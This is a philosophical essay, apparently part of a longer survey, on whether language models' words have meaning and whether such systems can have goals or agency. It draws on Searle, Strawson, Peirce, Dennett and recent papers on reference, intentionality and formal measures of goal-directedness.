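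Maps and sentences, however, are physical things that do seem to be about something. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle addressed them by comparing three remarks about thirst. A man who says he is thirsty reports a state that really is directed at drinking, regardless of how anyone else interprets it. Searle called this intrinsic intentionality. The French sentence *j'ai grand soif* is also about thirst, but only because French speakers use those sounds that way, so its intentionality is derived. A gardener who says his lawn is thirsty doesn't believe that the grass wants anything. Searle called this as-if intentionality and regarded it as a figure of speech, not another kind of intentionality.

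Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, uses a thermometer to illustrate the difference between intrinsic and derived intentionality. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one has made a mistake, but a thermometer that reads 22°C in a freezing room has only malfunctioned, because the reading never meant anything to the thermometer.

On this scheme, a language has at most derived intentionality, and few people would claim it has more. But philosophers disagree about whether a language model's words have even derived intentionality, and about whether anything inside the model has intrinsic intentionality.

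### Strawson and Peirce

The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that aboutness comes from speakers. In "On Referring" (1950) he considered the sentence "The king of France is wise". Someone who said this under Louis XIV was talking about Louis XIV, and someone who said it under Louis XV was talking about Louis XV. Someone who says it now is not talking about anybody. The sentence has the same meaning in all three cases, so its meaning alone cannot determine whom it is about. Strawson concluded that referring "is not something an expression does" but something people use expressions to do.

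This supports Farrell's remark about English. If words refer to nothing until somebody uses them, then a stock of words and rules refers to nothing, and it is hard to see how it could want anything. But a language model produces expressions in answer to particular questions, and Strawson's point does not settle whether this counts as using them.

In two essays of 1868, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce rejected Descartes's idea that we know our own thoughts simply by looking inward. He argued that all thought is in signs, and that each thought gets its meaning from later thoughts that interpret it, much as a word is explained in other words. He concluded that a person is a sign too, and wrote that "my language is the sum total of myself".

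In *Not Minds, but Signs*, Picca (2025) argues that people should see language models as machines that recombine signs rather than as minds. Picca borrows Peirce's three-part analysis of a sign, although Peirce would have rejected the title's choice between minds and signs. The three parts are the sign itself, the object it stands for, and the interpretant, which is the understanding or other effect that the sign produces. In Picca's view, a model supplies only the sign. It has no access to the object, and the interpretant arises when a person reads the text.

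If Peirce is right that people are systems of signs, then a system of signs can have a mind, though it doesn't follow that English has one. A defender of Farrell can reply that Peirce and Saussure meant different things by "sign". Saussure's sign leaves out the thing it refers to, such as an actual sheep, whereas Peirce's includes both the sheep and the thoughts that follow. So perhaps English is a system of signs only in Saussure's sense and people only in Peirce's. This is a fair reply, but it means that we can't tell whether a model could have goals just by calling it a system of signs. A model that writes out its reasoning and continues from it does at least respond to its own earlier signs, though Peirce's followers would have to decide whether that counts as interpreting them.

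### No intentions, no meaning

Picca leaves the meaning of a model's text to its readers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that there is nothing there for readers to find:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and related attitudes, such as beliefs about what the words mean.
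2. Language models do not have these attitudes.
3. Therefore, what language models produce has no meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that meaning requires intentions, and their first example is an ambiguous word. Sita sees a bat for hitting balls stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they assume that she is talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because Sita meant the animal, even though nobody listening took it that way. Pronouns work similarly. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," "she" seems to refer to Maya until we learn that Sita can't see that far without her glasses.

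The argument extends beyond ambiguous words, because any string of sounds could belong to indefinitely many possible languages, and a speaker has to pick out one of them. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require speakers to think about conventions as they talk, which would rule out children and most adults. They require only an implicit intention. On their account, if Sita's thought about the animal leads her to say "bat", she implicitly intends the animal.

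They give several reasons for thinking that models lack even implicit intentions of this kind. A model's tokens are strings of characters that occur often, whether or not they mean anything. The network then works on vectors that could just as easily stand for amino acids or the brain activity of a fish. If you ask Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she tells you to take the F train to West 4th Street because she remembers that it goes there. They argue that a model has no memories of either place. It computes which tokens are likely to come next, because that is what developers train it to do from start to finish.

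Some of this is inaccurate. Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector for the animal and for the piece of equipment. The vector that enters a transformer is the same for both, but the vectors the transformer then computes differ depending on context. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that older embeddings gave "bank" a single vector for rivers and for finance, and that attention solves this problem. Describing all training as prediction also fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, which can score an entire answer that the model has written.

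Another part of their case survives these corrections. Even a vector that depends on context is a list of numbers, which somebody could in principle interpret in any number of ways. But the same is true of a pattern of firing neurons, and Sita's thoughts are still about bats. Their own account relies on her having two concepts that correspond to the two meanings and guide what she says. That account doesn't obviously rule out a network with one internal state for the animal and another for the equipment.

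Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept a strange consequence. When someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly, on their view there is no fact about whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment. Readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent English speaker wrote the sentence, and they choose the animal because that makes the answer useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare this with reading a sentence in the trail of an ant that happened to crawl in the right shape. But the ant's sentence is a coincidence, so unlike a chatbot, the ant can't be relied on to produce another.

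### Borrowing meaning from a community

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) contrasts the same ants with a logic student called Luke. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says he proved arithmetic incomplete, though Gödel actually did. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though the only thing of substance he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. Luke's beliefs therefore cannot be what connects the name "Peano" to Peano.

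According to externalism, a view that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made popular, a word's history connects it to what it refers to. Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. In Putnam's example, people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to beeches when they say "beech", because they defer to others who can. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the text in a model's training data also has this kind of history, so the model's isolation from the world is no reason to think that its words fail to refer. They imagine a man called Izzy who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. If Izzy learned to write messages about Peano, most people would accept that he was referring to Peano.

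This reply targets the claim that meaning requires intentions, or at least substantial ones. Mandelkern and Linzen defend the idea that a model's words refer, but they set aside whether the model itself refers and don't claim to have proved that it belongs to the speech community. The distinction between what words refer to and what a speaker refers to goes back to Kripke, and Strawson would presumably have objected to it.

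Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer them with Kripke's own words. Someone who hears the name Napoleon and decides to give it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. According to Kripke, a speaker who borrows a name's reference must intend to keep it. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that speakers may need a lightweight intention to do this, one that a small child could have without being able to describe it, and they leave open whether a model could have one too. The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest, since they agree about Luke and dispute only whether a model can do what he did without giving it any thought. Izzy's case does little to settle this, because he is a person and we naturally assume that he has intentions.

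Grindrod rejects the demand for intentions more thoroughly. Philosophers have separate theories of what makes mental states meaningful and what makes language meaningful, and he thinks most writers on language models have wrongly applied the theories of mental states. He agrees that models do not plausibly have mental states that are about things. But he thinks their sentences can still be meaningful if they meet the conditions for language, and words can get their meaning from a linguistic system that existed before the model.

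One of the theories Grindrod uses is Ruth Millikan's, which explains meaning through function, roughly in the biologist's sense. The function of a heart is to pump blood, because pumping blood kept earlier hearts in existence. Similarly, people go on using the word "rain" because it has helped speakers and hearers to deal with rain. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) summarises Grindrod as arguing that a model's words are about the world because the model produces them by exploiting a mapping between its internal states and states of the world. The paper adds that Millikan's theory, even if it is true, is neutral about whether the model does any of this intentionally. On this theory, a model's sentences could therefore have meaning even if the model has no mind.

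*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues instead that ChatGPT's words have meaning because programmers designed it to produce true and relevant sentences, and the design succeeded. The essay compares this to a bank's automatic messages. Its author and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account, where they receive messages from their bank addressed to "SAMUEL". Nobody at the bank is thinking of either Samuel, but each message refers to only one of them because people set up the system to work that way. The essay also uses ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is weak evidence, but the example of the two Samuels doesn't depend on it.

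### A name that nobody had used before

Communities and designers can explain how a model uses existing words. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald asked what happens when a model invents a word. They began by defending bibliotechnism, which is close to the view Farrell and Weatherby share that models are a cultural technology like the printing press. Bibliotechnism includes the claim that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

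A photocopied page from a biography of Shakespeare refers to him even if the page blew into the copier by accident, because somebody wrote the original. Most of what language models write isn't copied, so Lederman and Mahowald consider a simple program that swaps names in sentences and turns "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because its words come from people and the program preserves their structure. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models preserve a more general property, intelligibility, so that a model trained on intelligible text writes intelligible text but would write gibberish if trained on gibberish.

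Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a community might speak a language with exactly the same patterns as English but very different meanings. Training on its text would produce the same model, so the model can't be responding to what makes the text intelligible. Externalists can reply with Putnam's thought experiment about a planet just like Earth, except that the stuff in its rivers is not H₂O. Before they learn any chemistry, people there think and talk just as we did before we learned it, but their word "water" refers to the other stuff. If two identical speakers can mean different things, then the fact that two identical models learned from different languages does not show that neither means anything.

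Invented names are a harder problem for bibliotechnism. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and list some facts. It described a "Marion Starlight", whom they take to be Robespierre, who criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Nobody had called Robespierre by that name before, so there was no earlier use from which the name could get its reference.

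Lederman and Mahowald consider four other people or groups whose intentions might still give a model's words meaning. The people who rate a model's answers in training might supply the intentions, but models without that training can probably do the same task. If the developers supply them, then two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are, and only the chatbot's words would mean anything. The user who wrote the prompt is not a better candidate, because a random process might have produced the same prompt. Lederman and Mahowald find the reader the most promising candidate. But suppose a species of frog evolved to croak something like "rain" on the nights before wet days. A listener could learn about the weather from the croak, but a theory that lets readers supply the meaning in this way would implausibly imply that the frog speaks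 English.

The puzzle disappears if the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, which Lederman and Mahowald associate with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and intentions if assuming that it has them explains its behaviour well enough. They think this may already be true of language models, and they count the invented names as some evidence for it. They are disputing the claim that models lack intentions, not the claim that meaning requires them. They also consider their conclusion modest, because on many views fish have desires too, and few people see fish as a threat.

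The example is less clear than it looks, because much of the description also fits Saint-Just and Couthon, who sat on the Committee of Public Safety and went to the guillotine with Robespierre. Either something in the model settled which of the three men "Marion Starlight" referred to, or nothing did and Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about this name at least. Asking the model afterwards might not help, because the referent might be settled only then. Grindrod offers another answer by applying, besides Millikan's theory, Gareth Evans's account of naming. On that account, models can use existing names meaningfully but cannot take part in establishing what a name refers to. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with the view that the invented names mean nothing, although this view requires dismissing text that every reader seems to understand.

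### Whether sampling is choosing

Keshet is concerned with moral responsibility, and reaches it by way of intentionality:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformers have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard actions as their own.
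5. Therefore, transformers are not morally responsible for anything.

The argument depends mostly on a claim about transformers, for which Keshet draws on Saussure. A transformer learns how signs relate to other signs, so its outputs are about something only for the people who read them. It may assert that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, but it cannot reconcile the two or treat either as binding. Keshet thinks the same is true of models that write out their reasoning, because they choose among candidate answers by likelihood or an external score, not by recognising one reason as better than another.

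The sampling in the title is the random draw that produces each token. Developers can adjust how random the draw is with a setting called temperature, $T$, which divides the scores before the program turns them into probabilities:

$$P_T(w)=\frac{e^{z_w/T}}{\sum_v e^{z_v/T}}$$

Suppose a user asks whether to break a promise, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives "No" a probability of 90% and "Yes" 10%. At a temperature of 2, the probability of "No" falls to 75%, and at 0.5 it rises to nearly 99%. The program can also always pick the most likely token, which makes the answer "No" every time.

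Keshet is surely right that drawing a token at random is not choosing. Someone who rolls a die to decide whether to keep a promise has, if anything, avoided a choice. But "No" is the more likely answer because of the scores the model computes before the draw, and those scores remain when the developer removes the randomness. If a transformer chooses anything, it does so when it computes the scores. Keshet would answer that this computation is only a statistical mapping from inputs to outputs. But one could also describe a brain entirely as cells responding to other cells, and few people conclude from this that people never choose. To separate the two cases, Keshet needs the distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality.

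Dennett denied that there is such a difference. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he asked readers to imagine hibernating until the twenty-fifth century in a capsule protected by a robot they have built. Since nobody will be awake to instruct it, they design the robot to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. The robot's inner states get their meaning from its builders' purposes, so its intentionality is derived. But natural selection, Dennett argued, shaped human beings in much the same way, as machines that protect their genes. If the robot's intentionality is derived, then so is ours, and humans have no original intentionality that models lack.

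Keshet objects to Dennett's better-known proposal, that we may treat a system as having beliefs whenever this helps us predict it, on the grounds that a useful prediction doesn't show what the system is really like. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the argument about the robot. Searle's followers answer it better. They argue that human intentionality cannot have come from natural selection, because natural selection has no purposes to pass on, and talk of what genes want is like talk of a thirsty lawn. The robot would still look for energy whichever side is right.

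### From no meaning to no goals

Neither Hattiangadi and Schoubye nor Keshet concludes that language models have no goals. Their arguments would support Farrell only with the further premise that a system whose words mean nothing to it cannot have goals.

*Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* (Krzanowski, 2025) describes a case that makes this premise doubtful. A person copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. An Egyptologist could read the result, but the signs mean nothing to the copier. He still draws them deliberately. Presumably he also erases a bird he has drawn facing the wrong way, and finds another pen when the first runs dry. His goal is to reproduce the inscription, and its meaning plays no part in that goal.

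Krzanowski instead uses the case to show that even a conscious language model would not necessarily understand anything. In doing so, he distinguishes two kinds of directedness. Semantic intentionality belongs to beliefs and judgements, which can be true or false for whoever holds them. Goal-directed intentionality belongs to actions that aim at an outcome or follow a rule, and he holds that it does not presuppose meaning. If he is right, someone could accept everything Hattiangadi and Schoubye say about meaning and still think that models have goals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye mention a possible goal themselves, writing that if models have any implicit intentions, these are intentions to predict the missing token.

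Inferring that a model has no goals because its words have no meaning can also be circular. Freire and colleagues report that the philosopher Carlos Montemayor denied that GPT-3 had communicative intentions, partly on the grounds that it had no communicative goals or motivations. Someone who argues this way that a model's words are meaningless has already assumed that the model lacks at least some goals, so they cannot use that conclusion to show that it has none.

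A defender of Farrell has a good answer to the copier example. The man can't read hieroglyphs, but he knows what a pen is and what copying is, and he wants to finish the job. His goal depends on thoughts that are about something, though not on the thoughts the inscription expresses. If he had no such thoughts, the defender would say, there would be no reason to call his movements an attempt at anything. On this view, the case shows that an agent can pursue a goal without understanding certain signs, but it doesn't show that something without intentionality could pursue one.

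To apply this to language models, the defender would have to show that nothing inside them is about anything, which is a much stronger claim than that their sentences are meaningless. It also conflicts with the ordinary habit of saying that machines such as autopilots have goals. An autopilot holds an aircraft at a set altitude and brings it back when a gust pushes it down. The defender can call this goal a figure of speech, like the lawn's thirst, but a lawn that nobody waters just turns brown, whereas the autopilot corrects the altitude. One can still reserve the word "goal" for outcomes that a system itself wants. An autopilot presumably wants nothing, since it will hold a wrongly set altitude even with a mountain ahead.

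## Goals and agency: what a system must do to have them

Judging Farrell's claim that systems of signs lack goals requires deciding what a goal is. An autopilot, for example, has a goal in one sense and perhaps not in another. The definitions that philosophers and engineers have proposed fall roughly into four groups. A goal may be an outcome that a system keeps restoring, one that selection or learning shaped it to produce, one whose pursuit best explains its behaviour, or one that matters to the system itself. Agency is the capacity to act towards goals of one's own, and the four groups also differ on what makes a goal one's own.

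### Correcting for disturbances

In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow explained purpose in terms of feedback. A purposeful machine detects how far it is from some outcome and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat set to 20°C does this by running the heating longer if somebody opens a window and switching it off earlier if the sun comes out.

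This account is appealing because it explains purpose by present causes. A reading of the current temperature can turn on the heating, whereas a warm room that doesn't exist yet can't cause anything. The account is also easy to apply, since one only has to disturb the system and see whether the outcome returns. By this test, the stable share of "dived" speakers was not a goal, because nothing restored it once speakers made more errors than the learners assumed.

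The usual objection is that the account attributes goals to too many things. Few people want to say that a thermostat has a goal, and a marble in a bowl seems to qualify too, because it rolls back to the bottom when pushed up the side. A defender can answer that the marble registers nothing. The thermostat has a part whose state depends on the temperature and controls the heating, while the marble rolls back only because of its weight and the shape of the bowl.

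In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed a stricter test. They define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently, provided it had a chance to find out. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers minded high prices more. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, since it would sit there just the same if the pipe were wider.

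Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so 75% of the time the mouse goes the way it chose, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. A mouse that heads right gets the cheese with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1$, or 0.7, and one that heads left gets it with probability 0.3. Suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75% of the time. A mouse that has learned about the change will head left, because it will probably end up on the right. A clockwork mouse that always runs right will keep running right, and will now get the cheese 30% of the time.

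A thermostat doesn't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooling unit, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold. Its designers would have wired it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat on its own. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, because once training ends, such a program generally won't adapt until somebody retrains it. This is less clear for language models. Their weights stay fixed during a conversation, but a model that reads that two commands have swapped effects can start using the other one.

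### Functions from selection and learning

A thermostat with a broken sensor is failing at something, but the feedback account can't easily explain what, because on that account a thermostat that corrects nothing has no goal. Millikan's theory can explain the failure because it bases function on history. A heart that stops beating still has the function that kept earlier hearts in existence. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske applied a similar idea to learning. A rat learns to press a lever when it hears a tone, because pressing after the tone has brought food. A brain state that registers the tone comes to cause the pressing because it registers the tone. If the experimenter stops supplying food, the pressing still has a purpose, though it fails to achieve it.

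The best-known hard case for such theories is Donald Davidson's swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, assembles an exact copy of a man out of the debris. The copy walks to the man's house and appears to look for his keys. Because the copy has no history of selection or learning, a strict historical theory implies that none of its parts has a function and that it isn't looking for anything. Most people find this consequence hard to accept, but Millikan accepted it.

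A more practical difficulty is that a history can fit several functions equally well. A frog snaps at flies, and also at small dark pellets rolled past it. Its ancestors survived because most of the small dark things around them were flies. So the function of the frog's visual system might be to find flies or to find small dark moving things, and its history doesn't obviously favour either.

In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They observe that the two standard sources of purpose, natural selection and design, don't suit it well. It has no ancestors or genes for natural selection to work on, and although engineers choose the program and the data, the training procedure sets billions of weights that nobody can read. Cappelen and Dever therefore suggest a third source, developmental history. During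 training, weights that score well persist and weights that score badly diminish. They think it would be unacceptably anthropocentric to accept that feedback from evolution can create purpose but deny that feedback from training can.

Evolution selects among many organisms, whereas training adjusts a single network, but this difference doesn't seem important, since Dretske's rat is also a single learner. The frog's problem is more serious. Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT aims at truth because it learned from texts whose writers were mostly trying to say true things. But pretraining rewards a network just as much for predicting the next word of a novel or a lie. The aim of continuing a text as its writer would fits this history at least as well as the aim of telling the truth. The philosopher Emma Borg raises a related objection, that the standard for a model's output is plausibility.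 Cappelen and Dever reply that people also make things up and still aim at truth. This answers the complaint that ChatGPT says too many false things, but it doesn't show which of the two aims training produced.

### Whose goals they are

Even if training gives a model goals, they might belong to the company that trained it or to the person who uses it. Weatherby's remark that agentic AI has no agency unless people cede theirs to it suggests this. For example, when a sat-nav finds the way to the airport, the goal of catching a plane belongs to the driver.

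Cappelen and Dever reply that a model can choose a goal. If a user gives ChatGPT a chess position and asks it to decide whether to play for a win or a loss, it can pick one and play accordingly. An obvious objection is that it chose only because the user told it to. They respond that people seldom choose their interests on the basis of some further interest either, and that a child's love of music may be her own even if her parents are entirely responsible for it.

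The philosopher Sven Nyholm gives a different reason for attributing the goals to humans, which is that people initiate, supervise and manage what robots do. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, answers that a system need not act as an agent all the time to be one, since a hibernating animal is still the kind of thing that acts. List also imagines a military drone that patrols a coastline for months and responds to unforeseen threats. It would be odd to attribute each of the drone's turns to the officer who launched it.

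The objection seems to confuse the source of a goal with what is pursuing it. Suppose a customer pays a courier to deliver a parcel and the courier finds the bridge closed. The customer is the reason for the delivery but doesn't know about the bridge, and it is the courier who looks for another road. In the functional sense, a goal is an outcome that behaviour adjusts to reach, so the courier has the goal of delivering the parcel no matter who thought of it, and so would a robot that found the same road. Whether the robot wants to deliver the parcel and who is liable if it injures someone are separate questions.

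### The intentional stance

Anyone playing chess against a computer can predict many of its moves without knowing anything about its program, by asking what a player who knew the rules and wanted to win would do. Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, in contrast to the physical stance, which predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. On his view, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance has beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them.

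The best argument for this view is that it describes how we already treat one another. We conclude that a colleague wants coffee without examining her neurons. In 1981 Ned Block described a hard case for the view, a machine with a stored reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would talk as sensibly as a person, and the intentional stance would predict its replies very well, although it only looks them up. Dennett's defenders can point out that the table of replies would be too large to fit in the universe, so perhaps we should not trust our reactions to it. But the case suggests that it matters how a system produces its behaviour.

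List accepts Dennett's test but rejects the idea that agency depends on an observer. If we cannot explain what a system does without attributing goals to it, that is evidence that it has them, just as the success of theories of gravity is evidence of gravity. Passing the test does not itself give the system goals, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but does not give them the ability.

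List uses this result in an argument about free will. He says that a system has free will if it acts towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires, it has alternatives to choose from, and its beliefs and desires control what it does. Control means that the action varies with the mental state. For example, List raises his arm in a committee because he intends to vote yes, and he would have kept it down without that intention. He thinks a computer can have alternatives even if its program is deterministic, because whether it has them depends on whether our best account of it as an agent includes other options. Similarly, List still has a choice of drinks in a restaurant even if a friend can predict that he will order a soft drink. He argues that nothing about computers prevents them from meeting all three conditions, but he does not claim that any existing AI system does.

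List thinks the thermostat and the chess computer do not have free will, because a mechanical explanation of either works at least as well. The chess computer turns each position into one particular next position, and a table of these transitions would not mention choices. This seems right about the thermostat but doubtful about the chess computer. Nobody could write out the whole table, and the short way to specify it is to say that the program picks the move with the highest value, which again describes the program as having a goal. List acknowledges this possible objection in a footnote.

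Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, found a way to turn the comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that assigns outputs to inputs, and an agent by a goal that it usually acts to reach. An observer starts by giving each description a probability of 50% and updates on what the system does:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the behaviour averaged over the goals an agent might have, and $M_d$ is its probability averaged over the possible devices. In the simulations, a triangle moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. There were only four possible goals, one for each balloon, but about 280 trillion possible devices. Because the devices could together produce almost any path, each particular path was improbable on the device hypothesis. A path straight to the red balloon was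 therefore strong evidence for an agent. Other paths, such as one that followed the walls, fitted a device better.

Orseau and colleagues also compare goal-based and mechanical descriptions of a stone, a thermostat and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. Newton's laws explain a falling stone more simply than a desire to reach the ground, which would leave its parabolic path unexplained. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating below 20°C" is about as short as "keep the room near 20°C". AlphaGo's policy network, the part that suggests moves, plays well even without searching through future positions. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at go" is very short. Orseau and colleagues have a better argument than List, at least about game programs too large for anyone to follow.

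Their title calls the definition relative because it depends on the observer's computing power. An observer with unlimited computing time could turn any description of an agent into a description of a device by adding a program that works out how to reach the goal. This would lengthen the description by a fixed amount, however long the behaviour went on. The advantage of talking about goals is therefore greatest for observers with limited computing time, as all real observers are.

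### A coin and an agent

Kenton and colleagues criticise Orseau and colleagues for looking only at what a system actually does. Their rock would seem to be an agent by that standard, and a system that chooses between two options, such as left and right, shows hardly any behaviour to explain.

Suppose a target is always on the left. An agent trying to reach it goes left 90% of the time and makes a mistake the other 10%. A weighted coin also comes up left 90% of the time. An observer can't tell from the results which is which. If the observer sees 18 lefts in 20 trials, Orseau and colleagues' formulas give that sequence a probability of 1 in 3,990 under both hypotheses, so the chance that it came from an agent stays at 50%.

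MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a measure that gives a number instead of a verdict. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. The measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

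In this formula, $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, and $U$ is a utility function, which represents the goal by giving each outcome a value. Each $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available when the system makes it, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The set $\Pi_U$ contains imaginary agents that pursue $U$ with every degree of competence, from useless to perfect. "Maximum entropy" means that each of these agents is as random as its degree of success allows, which avoids assuming anything about it beyond its goal and how well it does. The formula takes the score of the imaginary agent that best predicts the real behaviour and subtracts the score of a random guess.

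For a single choice between left and right, with a utility of 1 for reaching the target and −1 for missing it, an imaginary agent reaches the target with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ measures competence. At $\beta=0$ the agent chooses at random, and it gets closer to perfection as $\beta$ grows. MacDermott and colleagues work through a mouse that goes towards its cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction has $\beta=\log 2$, and the mouse scores 0.19 nats. (A nat is a unit of information that uses natural logarithms. The result of a fair coin toss contains 0.69 of them.) A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options.

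The agent that reaches its target 90% of the time has $\beta=\log 3$ and a score of

$$0.9\log 0.9+0.1\log 0.1+\log 2\approx 0.37$$

and the coin gets exactly the same. Now put the target on the right in half of the trials, where the agent can see it. The agent still reaches it 90% of the time and still scores 0.37. The coin goes on landing on the left, so it reaches the target in only 50% of trials, and its score drops to zero. With ten trials on each side, Orseau and colleagues' method now separates them too. The probability of an agent rises to about 75% for the agent, which reached the target nine times in ten on both sides, and it falls to 0.3% for the coin. Only varied circumstances can distinguish a bias from a goal, and the number of trials makes no difference if the circumstances stay the same.

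If the target is always on the right, the coin's score goes back up to 0.37, because a system can score on MEG by avoiding an outcome as well as by reaching it, and the coin misses the target 90% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such scores a minus sign. They also show that a system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect.

A more troublesome result is that the score depends on which outcome the observer chooses. The coin scores zero for reaching the moving target but 0.37 for landing on the left, wherever the target is. An observer can always redescribe a bias as the goal of producing whatever the system is biased towards. In the same way, English could have the goal of getting rid of "whom". MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system that always responds in the same way to the same input gets the maximum score for the goal of doing what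 it does. They conclude that measuring a language model against its own text would not be very informative. An interesting goal has to concern something beyond the output, such as whether the reader books the flight.

Success at an easy goal is also weak evidence that a system has that goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested a measure of goal-directedness on a program that crossed a small grid, with a cliff along one edge and wind that sometimes blew it towards the drop. As they enlarged the destination, the program's score for the goal of reaching it fell, although the program was still doing as well as possible. When the measure instead searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the program headed for the nearest squares of the destination, as if its goal were to reach those in particular.

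The swap in the coin case changes where each action leads, so it is a small version of Kenton and colleagues' test. The thermostat passes if the weather changes and fails if the heater starts cooling. People fail some swaps too. A hotel guest who doesn't know the taps are swapped will turn the left one for hot water and get cold, though she will probably work it out in a few seconds. It therefore seems better to ask over what range of changes a system keeps reaching an outcome than whether it has a goal at all. The coin has no such range, the thermostat has a narrow one and the hotel guest has a very wide one.

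### Goals that matter to the system

None of this requires that anything be at stake for the system. A thermostat that lets a room freeze isn't harmed, even if the people in the room are. Some philosophers think this disqualifies it as an agent. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024), which belongs to a tradition that explains minds by the activity of living bodies, sets three conditions for agency. An agent must produce and maintain itself as something distinct from its surroundings. Its norms, the standards by which things go well or badly for it, must come from this activity. And it must be the source of its interactions with its environment, adjusting them to meet those norms.

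Their model case is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Its metabolism builds the membrane and chemical machinery it is made of. Because this process can fail, sugar is good for the bacterium and some poisons are bad for it, whatever an observer may think. The bacterium also steers itself towards the sugar. A hospital patient being fed by a nurse meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the nurse is the one acting.

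This account explains well why the thermostat's goal seems borrowed. Without people who want a warm room, there is no reason to call 20°C a success and 5°C a failure. The bacterium's outcomes can be called successes or failures whatever people want, because some of them let it continue to exist and others don't.

People often pursue goals that do nothing for their survival, and some starve themselves for a political cause. Barandiaran and Almendros allow for this by extending the account from metabolism to habits. A person's habits support one another and form an identity that the person maintains by acting on it. For example, a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right because she is a philosopher. The account has more difficulty with a honeybee, which usually dies when it stings a mammal and presumably has no self-image to live up to. If the real individual is the colony, it becomes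 less clear why a company, or a fleet of robots that repair one another, could not be an individual too.

According to Barandiaran and Almendros, ChatGPT fails the first two conditions and only partly meets the third. It doesn't maintain itself, since people and power stations keep it running. Its standards come from a training score external to its operation. And it mostly responds to prompts, although it gains some independence when developers let it keep notes, make plans and use tools. Because it learned from the writing of people with purposes, they call its output "purpose-structured", but not purposeful. They also say that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless somebody prompts it. This is no longer true of models that write out their reasoning, which often stop halfway and correct themselves.

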